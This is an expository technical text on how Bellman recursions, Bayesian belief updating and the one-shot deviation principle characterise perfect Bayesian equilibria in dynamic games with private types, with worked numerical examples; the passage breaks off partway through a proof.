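# Bellman recursions as equilibrium constraints in dynamic games with private types

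## Private types, beliefs and the Bellman equation

A dynamic game with private types models people or organisations who act over several periods while each knows something that the others do not. For example, a bidder in a series of auctions knows what the goods are worth to her, and a firm knows its own costs. Game theorists call this private knowledge the player's type. The other players cannot see it, but they draw conclusions about it from the actions they observe.

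A Bellman recursion is an equation that splits a player's long-run payoff into the current period's payoff and the expected payoff from the next period on. In equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other plan for the whole game. Bellman recursions replace this requirement with many smaller ones, that wherever a player may have to act, no single action does better than the planned one. Each smaller requirement is an inequality, and a finite game has finitely many. Researchers can solve these inequalities to find an equilibrium, test a proposed equilibrium against them, or use them to infer unobserved payoffs from observed behaviour. The inequalities also limit what a designer of rules can achieve.

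### The Bellman equation for one decision maker

Suppose first that one person is making decisions, with no other players to anticipate. If they know how much each possible situation tomorrow is worth, they only have to choose today's action. This relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the situation to which that decision led. The obvious alternative is to list every possible plan, compute the return from each and pick the plan with the largest. Bellman (1954) objected in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that this list becomes unmanageable after even a moderate number of stages and holds far more information than anyone needs.

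Write s for the current situation (the "state"), r(s,a) for this period's payoff from action a, and δ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies payoffs that arrive one period later. The Bellman equation is then

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + δ · E[V(s′) | s,a] },

where s′ is next period's state and E stands for the expected value. The expression in braces is the action value Q(s,a), the expected payoff of taking action a now and following the optimal plan afterwards. Its second term is the continuation value.

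Suppose the owner of a painting has an offer of 60 today. Tomorrow will bring a last offer, either 100 or 40 with equal probability, and an unsold painting is worth 50 to the owner. With δ = 0.9 the solution takes three lines:

1. Tomorrow: V(100) = max(100, 50) = 100, and V(40) = max(40, 50) = 50.
2. Waiting today: Q(wait) = 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 50) = 67.5.
3. Today: V = max(60, 67.5) = 67.5, so the owner waits.

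There are five complete plans (sell now, or wait and adopt one of four rules for tomorrow's two possible offers), but the calculation never compares more than two options at a time. Its result can be written as inequalities: Q(wait) ≥ Q(sell) today, and one more for each of tomorrow's offers. This form carries over to games, where no single person maximises on behalf of everybody. Bellman noted that the value of a decision problem is unique even when several policies attain it. This does not carry over to games, since one game may have several equilibria with different payoffs.

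### Private types and Bayes' rule

When a player's payoff depends on what others do, the player has to predict their actions, which depend on what they know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two competing firms that don't know each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on its beliefs about firm 2's costs, its beliefs about firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's costs, and so on.

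Harsanyi replaced this regress with a lottery that draws a type for every player from one joint probability distribution before play begins. All players know the distribution, but each learns only their own type. In the example of the two firms, a firm's type includes its costs, its finances and how much it has found out about its rival, so a type can affect beliefs as well as payoffs. The result is a Bayesian game. The lottery need not have really taken place. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) distinguishes partial knowledge of an actual chance event from "genuine" incomplete information, and notes that the same mathematical structure can represent both.

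A player's first beliefs about the others come from the joint distribution p, conditional on the player's own type. If θ_i is player i's type and θ_-i stands for the types of all the others, then

μ_i(θ_-i | θ_i) = p(θ_i, θ_-i) / p(θ_i).

When types are independent, a player learns nothing about the others from its own type, so all of its types start from the same belief. When types are correlated, different types of the same player start from different beliefs. Suppose two mining firms own neighbouring plots, so their costs depend on the same geology. Both have low costs with probability 0.4 and both have high costs with probability 0.4; each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. If firm 1 has low costs, it believes its rival has low costs with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If firm 1 has high costs, that probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An outsider who knows neither firm's costs would put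 it at 0.5.

Actions then bring further news. Let h be the public history, meaning everything that all players have observed so far, usually the past actions. Let π_j(a_j | h, θ_j) be the probability with which player j takes action a_j after h when j's type is θ_j. For two players whose types stay fixed, Bayes' rule gives player i's new belief after i sees a_j:

μ_i(θ_j | h, a_j, θ_i) = μ_i(θ_j | h, θ_i) · π_j(a_j | h, θ_j) / Σ_θ′ μ_i(θ′ | h, θ_i) · π_j(a_j | h, θ′).

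The numerator is the probability i assigns to j having type θ_j and taking this action. The denominator is the total probability of the action over all of j's possible types. If types change over time, a further step updates the belief to account for the change. Suppose firm 2 invests in new equipment before firm 1 acts. The table gives the probability that firm 2 has low costs under two assumptions about firm 2's strategy.

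| Who holds the belief | Before | After investment, if a low-cost firm 2 invests with probability 0.9 and a high-cost one with 0.3 | After investment, if firm 2 invests with probability 0.9 whatever its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 with low costs | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Firm 1 with high costs | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Outsider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Down a column, different types of firm 1 hold different beliefs after the same observation. A model with correlated types therefore needs a type-dependent belief, μ_i(θ_-i | h, θ_i), and cannot give player i the outsider's belief. Across a row, firm 1 learns a lot or nothing from the same investment, depending on the strategy it attributes to firm 2.

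### Strategies, assessments and equilibrium

A strategy for player i specifies π_i(a_i | h, θ_i) for every public history and every type, including histories nobody expects to occur. An assessment is a strategy for every player together with a belief at every point where a player may have to act. The interim value V_i(h, θ_i) is player i's expected payoff from history h on, once i knows the current type. It depends on all the strategies and on i's belief at h.

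An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every history and for every type, no player can raise V_i(h, θ_i) by changing strategy while the others' strategies and the beliefs stay fixed. A sequentially rational assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if its beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

Three related notions differ from this one as follows:

- In a Nash equilibrium no player gains by switching strategy at the start of the game, which leaves room for threats that a player would not carry out if it came to the point.
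- A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, but under private types the whole game is often the only subgame, so the extra condition may exclude nothing.
- Sequential equilibrium is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium: the strategies and beliefs must together be the limit of a sequence in which every action has positive probability and every belief comes from Bayes' rule.

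Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ on what players may believe where Bayes' rule does not apply. If firm 2's strategy is to invest whatever its costs and firm 2 then fails to invest, the formula above becomes zero divided by zero. Such a history is off-path, meaning that it has probability zero if everyone follows the strategies. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, review several answers to what firm 1 may believe there. Fudenberg and Tirole, who introduced the name perfect Bayesian equilibrium, worked with independent types. In their version, a surprise from one player changes beliefs about that player only, and all types of an observer share the same beliefs about the others. The second condition cannot hold in general for the mining firms, whose beliefs differ by type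 from the outset. Bonanno's later definition covers finite games in general and requires that one ranking of all histories by plausibility fit both the strategies and the beliefs. Konicki and colleagues adopt it because a computer can check it more easily than the limit condition in sequential equilibrium.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use a looser rule. After a surprise, a player may hold any belief that gives zero probability to sequences of types that could not have occurred under any strategies. A more pessimistic belief after a surprise can deter a deviation that would be profitable under a milder one, so two papers may report different equilibria for the same game and both be correct.

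Definitions also differ on where optimality must hold. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, require it only at histories with non-zero probability, a weaker condition than the one above. When types form a continuum, many authors who assume a common prior let optimality fail for a set of types of probability zero. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) explains that this exemption makes no sense when players share no distribution for judging which sets are negligible, so optimality must then hold for every type.

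### The circular dependence of strategies and beliefs

In the painting example, the probabilities of tomorrow's offers were facts about the world, but in a game with private types the corresponding probabilities are beliefs about other people. These beliefs depend on the strategies that the analyst wants to find.

In the mining example, suppose firm 1 sees whether firm 2 invests and then decides whether to enter firm 2's market. Entry is profitable only if firm 2 is more likely to have high costs than low ones. If only a low-cost firm 2 invests, firm 1 infers from investment that firm 2 has low costs and stays out. But then a high-cost firm 2 would also want to invest, provided that keeping firm 1 out is worth the expense. If both types invest, firm 1 learns nothing from investment. A high-cost firm 1 then keeps its initial belief of 0.2 that firm 2 has low costs and enters, so a high-cost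 firm 2 has spent its money without deterring this rival. An analyst therefore has to solve for beliefs and strategies together.

Signalling occurs when a player's actions reveal private information that others then use. Ouyang and colleagues trace the "circular dependence" of strategies and beliefs to signalling. They show that signalling can arise even when a player's private information does not affect anyone else's payoff, because the others can use it to predict what the player will do next. The circular dependence disappears if today's private information does not affect anybody's payoff from the next period on. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, give the example of firms that draw new set-up costs independently in every period. An analyst can work out the beliefs in such a game before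 knowing the strategies, and then solve for the strategies by backward induction.

Pan and colleagues analyse a recent case in which the dependence is central. A defender knows which of several sites is the real asset and divides resources between it and the decoys. The attacker watches where the resources go while moving towards a site. Resources on a decoy mislead the attacker only to the extent that the attacker thinks a defender of the real asset might have placed them elsewhere. Putting them on a decoy also takes protection away from the real asset, and in equilibrium the defender deceives only when deception improves the defence.

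The size of the problem makes the circularity worse. Strategies and beliefs both depend on the history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Two players with two actions each produce four combinations per period, so there are more than a million public histories after ten periods, and each needs a strategy and a belief for every type. Vasal and colleagues describe the search for an equilibrium as one fixed-point equation over all strategies and beliefs for the entire game. A fixed point is a set of strategies that are optimal under the beliefs they generate.

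Bellman recursions break this large problem into one-period problems. The user first writes the recursions, which express each player's value at a history through the values at the histories that can follow. The recursions give the list of inequalities, which is short because it is enough to test departures at one decision point at a time. Where the game allows it, the third step shrinks the state by replacing the ever longer history with a public belief (the probabilities over types that an outsider would hold). The user then solves the inequalities, either backward from the last period or all together, and checks the answer against the full list. The circularity remains within each period, and a single step can still be hard. In the method of Vasal and colleagues, every backward step involves a fixed-point equation for every possible public belief. *Sequential decomposition of repeated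 games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) reports that the work grows linearly with the length of the game, compared with double-exponentially without the decomposition.

### From Bellman to belief-based recursions

Bellman's survey already contains a recursion for two gamblers who each try to ruin the other, with a maximum and a minimum where the one-person equation has only a maximum. It cites a then-new paper by Lloyd Shapley, *Stochastic games* (1953), whose model Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players with opposed interests move between finitely many states, and at every step the game has some chance of ending. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, every such game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Sorin,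 in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, writes Shapley's recursion in a form close to Bellman's, as the current payoff plus the expected value of the next state, with the value of a one-shot game in place of the maximum. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Fink later extended the existence result to many players whose interests need not be opposed.

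In Shapley's games, both players see the state. Harsanyi's three papers of 1967 and 1968 showed how to model private information, but combining the two approaches took decades because the state must then include the players' beliefs. From about 2012, Ashutosh Nayyar and co-authors converted certain games with private information into games in which everyone has the same information, and solved these by backward induction. Their conversion requires that beliefs not depend on past strategies, which excludes signalling. In 2015, two groups at the University of Michigan (Ouyang and colleagues, and Vasal and colleagues) removed that restriction for games in which the players' types evolve independently of one another, given the actions.

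*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) proves a Bellman equation over beliefs for zero-sum games in which the players only partly observe the state. In *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026), the players choose when to stop a random process, and their equilibrium strategies depend on its current state and the less informed player's current belief.

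## Writing the recursions

Writing a recursion for the interim value V_i(h, θ_i) requires tracking what each player knows at every step, and most errors come from failing to do so.

### From the discounted sum to V and Q

Suppose for now that types stay fixed. Let a be the actions of all players this period, (h,a) the public history that results, and u_i(θ,a) player i's payoff this period, which may depend on everybody's type. Let G be the discounted sum of i's payoffs from this period on and G′ the same sum from next period on, so that G = u_i(θ,a) + δG′. The derivation takes four lines:

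1. V_i(h,θ_i) = E[ G | h,θ_i ], by definition.
2. V_i(h,θ_i) = E[ u_i(θ,a) + δG′ | h,θ_i ], after splitting off the current period.
3. V_i(h,θ_i) = E[ u_i(θ,a) + δ·E[G′ | h,a,θ_i] | h,θ_i ], by iterated expectations.
4. V_i(h,θ_i) = E[ u_i(θ,a) + δ·V_i((h,a),θ_i) | h,θ_i ], because the inner expectation is next period's interim value.

Line 3 holds because player i's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts i might make tomorrow, when i will know more. The inner expectation therefore conditions on exactly what i will know next period: the old history, this period's actions and i's own type. It doesn't condition on the other players' types, which i still won't have seen.

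What remains is to write out the outer expectation. Player i's own action comes from its strategy. The others' types come from i's belief, and their actions from their strategies at those types. Write π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i) for the product of the others' action probabilities (they choose at the same time and randomise independently). Then

V_i(h,θ_i) = Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | h,θ_i) · Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i),

Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = Σ_{θ_-i} μ_i(θ_-i | h,θ_i) Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i) · [ u_i(θ,a) + δV_i((h,a),θ_i) ].

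V and Q are related in the same way as for a single decision maker. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the value of a policy is the average of its action values, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each action. The difference here is the belief μ_i.

The ex ante value averages once more, over the player's own type:

J_i(h) = Σ_{θ_i} b(θ_i | h) · V_i(h,θ_i),

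where b is the public belief. It is the payoff that an outsider would expect player i to get.

The others' types do not appear in the continuation value V_i((h,a),θ_i), although they obviously affect what will happen. Their influence is inside it, through the belief that i will hold after seeing a. Pan and colleagues show this step explicitly for the attacker in their game of decoys. They first compute what would follow for each possible real asset θ. Call this W(h,θ). It obeys a recursion with no beliefs in it, since it takes θ as known. The attacker's own value is the belief-weighted average of these numbers, but its first version is not yet a recursion, because today's beliefs multiply tomorrow's W. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of the defender's observed action v repairs it:

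Σ_θ b(θ) · π(v | h,θ) · W(h′,θ) = P(v | h) · Σ_θ b′(θ) · W(h′,θ).

Here h′ is the next history, P(v | h) is the total probability of v, and b′ is the belief updated by Bayes' rule. The sum on the right is the attacker's value next period, so Bayes' rule closes the recursion. To check a program that computes V_i for given strategies, an analyst can also compute the payoff for every combination of types without using beliefs, average these payoffs, and compare the result with V_i.

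### Why a player learns nothing from its own action

Line 4 is valid only if the belief inside V_i((h,a),θ_i) is the Bayesian update of the belief at h. To derive the update, start with the probability that player i assigns to the others having types θ_-i and everybody taking the actions a:

μ_i(θ_-i | h,θ_i) · π_i(a_i | h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i).

Then divide by the sum of this expression over all the types the others might have. The middle factor is the same in every term of the sum, so it cancels:

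μ_i(θ_-i | h,a,θ_i) = μ_i(θ_-i | h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i) / Σ_{θ′_-i} μ_i(θ′_-i | h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i | h,θ′_-i).

*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) uses this update for a defender and a computer user who may be an attacker. Player i's action drops out because i chose it knowing only h and θ_i, and i's belief is already conditioned on both. An outsider, however, learns about θ_i from a_i and, if types are correlated, something about θ_-i as well.

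A player's action may still determine what evidence arrives. A trader who can judge a partner only by dealing with them gets no evidence by staying away. Here the partner moves after the trader, so the partner's strategy depends on a history that includes the trader's action. That action affects what the trader observes, but it is not itself evidence of the partner's type.

The cancelled factor is zero when player i takes an action that its strategy gives probability zero. The formula after cancelling is still well defined, and i should keep using it, since i learns nothing about the other players from its own deviation. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) proves a version of this for sequential equilibrium in a game between a firm and an inspector with independent types, where each also remembers actions that the other has not seen. Neither player's belief about the other depends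 on these private memories. A strategic player's continuation value is then the same after all private histories consistent with the same public history, even if the player chooses different optimal actions after them.

After a surprise move by another player, the assessment has to supply the belief. That belief does not affect the recursion at h, because the move has weight zero in Q_i, but it does affect what is optimal after the move and what other players could gain by making it.

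### Types that change

Now let each player's type follow a Markov process, meaning that the chances for the next type depend only on the current type and the current actions. Write K_j(θ_j′ | θ_j,a) for the probability that player j moves from θ_j to θ_j′. If types evolve independently given the actions, and start out independent, the update has two stages. Player i first learns from j's action and then allows for the change:

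μ_i(θ_j′ | h,a) = Σ_{θ_j} μ_i(θ_j | h) · π_j(a_j | h,θ_j) · K_j(θ_j′ | θ_j,a) / Σ_{θ_j} μ_i(θ_j | h) · π_j(a_j | h,θ_j).

Suppose an action has raised the probability that a rival has low costs to 0.75. If low costs stay low with probability 0.9 and high costs become low with probability 0.2, the belief at the start of the next period is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. When the observed action had probability zero, Vasal and colleagues do not update the belief from the action and apply only the transition probabilities.

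In the recursion, the continuation becomes an average over player i's own next type:

Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) = Σ_{θ_-i} μ_i(θ_-i | h) Σ_{a_-i} π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i) · [ u_i(θ,a) + δ Σ_{θ_i′} K_i(θ_i′ | θ_i,a) · V_i((h,a),θ_i′) ].

Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, prove that the cancellation still holds in this setting, so a player's belief about the others depends on neither its own strategy nor the transition probabilities of its own type. Vasal and colleagues show that, with the others' strategies held fixed, any strategy that uses a player's earlier types can be replaced by one that uses only the current type and the public history and produces the same probabilities of types and actions in every period.

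Neither result holds when types are correlated. Let K(θ_i′,θ_-i′ | θ_i,θ_-i,a) be the joint probability of everybody's next types. Player i sees θ_i′ before acting again, and that observation is evidence about the others:

μ_i(θ_-i′ | h,a,θ_i,θ_i′) ∝ Σ_{θ_-i} μ_i(θ_-i | h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i | h,θ_-i) · K(θ_i′,θ_-i′ | θ_i,θ_-i,a).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total over θ_-i′.

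In the earlier example of two mining firms on neighbouring plots, firm 1 saw firm 2 invest and then believed that firm 2 had low costs with probability 0.92 if firm 1's own costs were low, and 0.43 if they were high. Suppose firm 2's costs stay fixed, while firm 1 draws a new cost level that matches firm 2's with probability 0.8, whatever firm 1's old costs were. When firm 1 finds that its new costs are high, its belief that firm 2 has low costs falls from 0.92 to 0.75 if its old costs were low, and from 0.43 to 0.16 if they were high.

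So two versions of firm 1 with the same current costs and public history hold very different beliefs, because they remember different pasts. When types are correlated and change over time, θ_i in V_i(h,θ_i) must therefore represent everything player i privately remembers, or a summary that preserves its beliefs. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) studies players who receive a new private signal about one fixed, hidden fact in every period. The summary is each player's current belief about that fact, which is updated by multiplying the old belief by the likelihoods of the player's own new signal and of the others' actions. Using beliefs as types could bring back Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs, but in this model the regress stops at the second step. Because signals are independent given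 the hidden fact, a player's own belief and public information determine what it believes about the others' beliefs.

### Which value may stand on the right-hand side

In all these cases, the continuation is the expected value of V_i at player i's next type, given everything i knows now. With a fixed type, the next type is the current one, so the expectation is V_i((h,a),θ_i). With an independent Markov type, it is the average over K_i. If the next type is drawn independently of the past, that average uses the same distribution for every current type, so the continuation reduces to J_i((h,a)).

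Most empirical work on competition between firms uses this last case. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the standard model, in which each firm has private shocks to its profit that are independent over time and across firms. The value on both sides of its recursion is an average over the firm's own shock, so J can take the place of V altogether:

J_i(x) = Σ_{θ_i} p_i(θ_i) · max over a_i of { expected u_i + δ·E[J_i(x′) | x,a_i] }.

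Here x is a public state, such as the number of firms in the market, that replaces the full history. The shock has a fixed distribution p_i, and an integral replaces the sum when shocks are continuous. The firms have nothing to infer about one another's future shocks.

The exact condition is stricter than "types are redrawn". In the notation used here, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) requires that the probability of next period's public state and types equal p(θ′) · P(x′ | x,a). New types must be independent of everything that came before, and old types may influence the next public state only through the actions. If a bad hidden cost shock directly raised the chance that a firm's plant closes next year, the firm would expect a worse future than J, even though it draws a new shock. The signals in Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos's model violate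 the condition for a different reason. They are new in each period, but they all concern the same hidden fact, so the old ones remain informative. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Stochastic Game with Interactive Information Acquisition*, can use J although their underlying state is persistent, because the state becomes public at the end of each period and old signals then add no information.

An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. A firm can invest 4 now in equipment that it needs to operate next period, which is the last. If it operates, it earns 10 with low costs and 2 with high costs. If it doesn't invest, it earns nothing. Outsiders give each cost level probability ½, and δ = 0.9. If the firm's strategy is to invest whatever its costs, investment reveals nothing about them, so the ex ante value next period is J = ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. The table gives the correct values under three assumptions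 about how costs develop.

| Costs next period | Continuation value, low costs now | Continuation value, high costs now | Q(invest), low costs now | Q(invest), high costs now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 10 | 2 | 5.00 | −2.20 |
| Same with probability 0.8, otherwise the other level | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.56 | −0.76 |
| New draw, each level with probability ½ | 6 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

J equals 6 in every row but is the right continuation value only in the last. With fixed costs, an analyst who used J would compute −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4 for both types and accept the strategy as optimal, although a high-cost firm that followed it would lose 2.2. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal the error, because the correct values, 5 and −2.2, also average 1.4. The analyst would also reject the correct answer, that only a low-cost firm invests. Under that strategy, outsiders who see an investment become certain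 that costs are low, so J rises to 10 and the analyst would wrongly compute a gain of 5 for a high-cost firm that invests.

A high-cost firm that invests may look like a low-cost firm to everyone else, but it still earns 2. Similarly, in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), an agent that misreports its type to the mechanism changes how the mechanism responds, but its continuation value is still the one for its true type.

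*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) notes that tracking whole histories easily makes equilibria intractable to compute, which is one reason to assume persistent types away. J is convenient, but a model with fresh type draws cannot represent a firm whose rivals gradually learn that its costs are low.

### Evaluating a strategy and finding a best response

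The recursion for V_i so far gives the payoff from a fixed strategy, whether or not that strategy is optimal, because it contains no maximum. It is linear in the unknown values. Chen and colleagues point out that the corresponding equations for a single decision maker form a linear system that anyone who knows the payoffs and transition probabilities can solve directly.

Finding a best response means replacing player i's average over actions by a maximum:

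V_i*(h,θ_i) = max over a_i of Q_i*(h,θ_i,a_i),

where Q_i* has the same form as Q_i but with V_i* as the continuation. The others' strategies stay as they are. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* makes the same observation for firms: once the rivals' strategies are fixed, each firm faces a dynamic programme for one decision maker. With private types, the "state" of that programme is the pair (h,θ_i), and the belief μ_i supplies the probabilities with which the others' actions lead to the next history. Randomising can't improve on the maximum, because an average of action values never exceeds the largest of them.

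Suppose a strategy tells a player to stay in a partnership for ever, which pays 1 per period, while leaving would pay 12 at once and nothing later. With δ = 0.9, evaluating the strategy gives V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Optimising gives V* = max(12, 1 + 0.9V*) = 12, since staying one more period and then leaving is worth only 11.8. The evaluation is correct, but the strategy is not a best response because the player could get 12. In equilibrium the two values are equal for every player, at every history and type. The one-shot deviation principle, covered in the next section, lets us test this using only the evaluated values.

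In the geometry described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the right-hand side of the recursion for each fixed strategy is an affine function of the values (a linear function plus a constant). Taking the maximum over strategies gives the upper envelope of these functions, which has a kink wherever the best action changes. Linear algebra is therefore enough to evaluate a fixed strategy, but not to find a best response.

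### Finite and infinite horizons

In a game with a last period T, V_i = 0 at every history after T. If players also receive a terminal payoff, it replaces the zero; Sinha and Anastasopoulos allow it to depend on a player's final type and on the final beliefs. For given strategies, the analyst can compute beliefs forward from the first period, specifying them wherever Bayes' rule does not determine them, and then compute values backward from the last period. With two players, two actions and two fixed types each, a three-period game has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 public histories at which players act, so there are 84 interim values, each requiring one line of arithmetic. When the strategies are unknown, the forward and backward computations depend on each other.

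An infinite game has no last period to start from, but discounting does the same job. Suppose the others' strategies and all belief updates are fixed and payoffs are bounded. Take any two guesses V and V′ for player i's values and put each into the right-hand side of the recursion. The current payoffs are identical and cancel. What remains is δ times an average of the differences between V and V′, so the two results differ by at most δ times the largest original difference. The same bound holds with the maximum, because two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference between the things compared:

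| max_a f(a) − max_a g(a) | ≤ max_a | f(a) − g(a) |.

Such a map is a contraction. Each application shrinks every error by the factor δ, so repeating it converges to the unique solution from any starting guess. The argument in *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) covers bounded functions on a general set of states, so whole histories can serve as states even though there are infinitely many.

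Chen and colleagues bound the number of rounds by ln(initial error / permitted error) / (1 − δ). With payoffs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.9, true values lie between 0 and 10, so a starting guess of zero is off by at most 10. Then 70 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.01, however many states there are. But a computer can't store a value for every history of an infinite game, so the analyst either stops after some number of periods or replaces the history with a summary of it.

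The contraction argument holds only when both guesses are evaluated against the same opponents' strategies and with the same beliefs. If opponents' strategies respond to the new values, the probabilities in the average change between rounds and the proof fails. With those strategies and beliefs fixed, the value of a best response is unique, but the game may still have several equilibria. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists. The theorem does not guarantee uniqueness, and the paper warns that several equilibria are the normal case. Its example of conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium is restrictive: a finite horizon, firms that start out alike, and only one firm able to invest in each period.

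### Common mistakes

Averaging over the other players' types with the prior is correct if types are drawn independently each period, but not if they persist. A subtler error is to use the correct belief today but hold it fixed when planning ahead. Suppose a trader can deal with the same partner in each of two periods, and the partner is either always honest or always a cheat, with equal probability. Dealing pays 4 with an honest partner and −5 with a cheat, and staying away pays 0. If the belief is held fixed, dealing loses 0.5 on average in each period, so the trader never starts. But one deal reveals the partner's type, so the trader can avoid a cheat in the second period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value of dealing today is −0.5 + 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 1.3.

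Two published versions of Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, an algorithm for choosing actions against players of unknown type, differ in whether they update beliefs during planning. The version in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) recomputes beliefs along every imagined future history, so it accounts for what an action might reveal. The version in *E-HBA* (2019) keeps the type probabilities at their values for the current history, which amounts to assuming that an opponent whose type is fixed draws a new one every period.

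Another mistake is to let a player use information it doesn't have. Suppose entering a market brings 6 if the rival has high costs and −4 if it has low costs, with equal probability, and staying out brings 0. A player who doesn't know the rival's costs can get max(½ × 6 − ½ × 4, 0) = 1. Putting the maximum inside the average gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, the expected value for a player who knows the rival's costs before choosing. The maximum must therefore be outside the sums over θ_-i and a_-i. Zhang and Zhu, for instance, define V for the types of all players, but take its expectation over the others' types before comparing strategies.

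If u_i depends on θ_-i and player i sees its payoff at the end of the period, the payoff is also evidence about the other players' types, and the update above is incomplete. Vasal and colleagues avoid this by assuming either that players see their payoffs only when the game is over or that a payoff depends only on the player's own type and the public actions. Huang and Zhu add random noise so that a player can't deduce the other's type from its payoff. But a noisy payoff would still give some information about that type, and their update leaves it out because it uses only the actions.

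The last mistake is to update other players' beliefs as if they knew about a deviation. They interpret player i's actions using the strategy they expect i to follow, so if i secretly changes its plan, they see different actions but interpret each one as before. Suppose only a low-cost firm is supposed to invest, at a cost of 3, and the rival will stay out next period if it thinks low costs are likely enough. Keeping the rival out is worth 5 to a high-cost firm, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the high-cost firm invests, the rival becomes certain that the firm has low costs and stays out, so the deviation gains −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. An analyst who updates the rival's belief as if the rival knew that both types now invest might conclude that the rival enters and the deviation loses 3, and so wrongly accept the original strategies as an equilibrium.

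In the optimisation problem of Sinha and Anastasopoulos, player i's behaviour appears in two places. Player i chooses the probabilities with which it acts, but the other players interpret its actions using the probabilities from the proposed equilibrium, which stay fixed while player i optimises.

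## From equilibrium to a finite list of inequalities

In the partnership example above, the strategy of staying for ever was worth 10, while leaving at once would have paid 12. That one comparison was enough to reject the strategy. An equilibrium has to pass every comparison of this kind:

V_i(h,θ_i) ≥ Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) for every player i, public history h, type θ_i and action a_i.

An analyst can compute both sides from the recursions for the proposed strategies and beliefs, without solving an optimisation problem. Since V_i is a weighted average of the action values, it can equal the largest of them only if the player never takes a worse action. The inequalities therefore imply

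π_i(a_i|h,θ_i) · [ V_i(h,θ_i) − Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) ] = 0,

which means that V_i = Q_i for every action the player takes with positive probability. If a player tosses a coin between an action worth 5 and an action worth 3, then V = 4 and the inequality for the better action fails. In equilibrium a player randomises only between equally good actions.

Every equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, because the player could have chosen the strategy of taking a_i once and then returning to the plan, which is called a one-shot deviation. Conversely, by the one-shot deviation principle, if no one-shot deviation raises a player's expected payoff at any history for any type, then no other change of strategy does either, however many decisions it alters. The principle requires a condition on beliefs and, in infinite games, a condition on payoffs.

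### Why one deviation at a time is enough

The list has to include inequalities at histories that nobody expects, because a player may have a profitable deviation that combines two changes, the first of which loses on its own. Suppose a firm plans never to train its staff and, if they were trained anyway, to go on using its old machine. Training costs 2 now, and trained staff could run a new machine that earns 5 more next period. With δ = 0.9, training alone loses 2, but training and then changing machines gains −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. The inequality at the start holds because it covers only the first change, but the inequality at the history after training fails, since changing machines there gains 5. The firm's own strategy rules that history out, so a list restricted to expected histories would omit the inequality that fails.

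In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Watson (2025) proves the general result by undoing deviations, starting from the last period. Suppose that a game has T periods, that the other players' strategies and player i's beliefs are fixed, and that all of i's inequalities hold. Let σ be any other strategy for player i.

1. Let t be the last period in which σ differs from π_i. At a history in period t, σ takes some action or mix of actions and follows π_i afterwards. Its value there is an average of the numbers Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i), so it is at most V_i(h,θ_i).
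2. Replace σ by π_i in period t only. The value at every history in period t stays the same or rises.
3. The value at earlier histories doesn't fall either. It consists of payoffs from before period t, which are the same as before, and a discounted average of the values in period t. The weights in that average depend on i's beliefs, the others' strategies and i's own earlier actions, and the replacement affects none of these.
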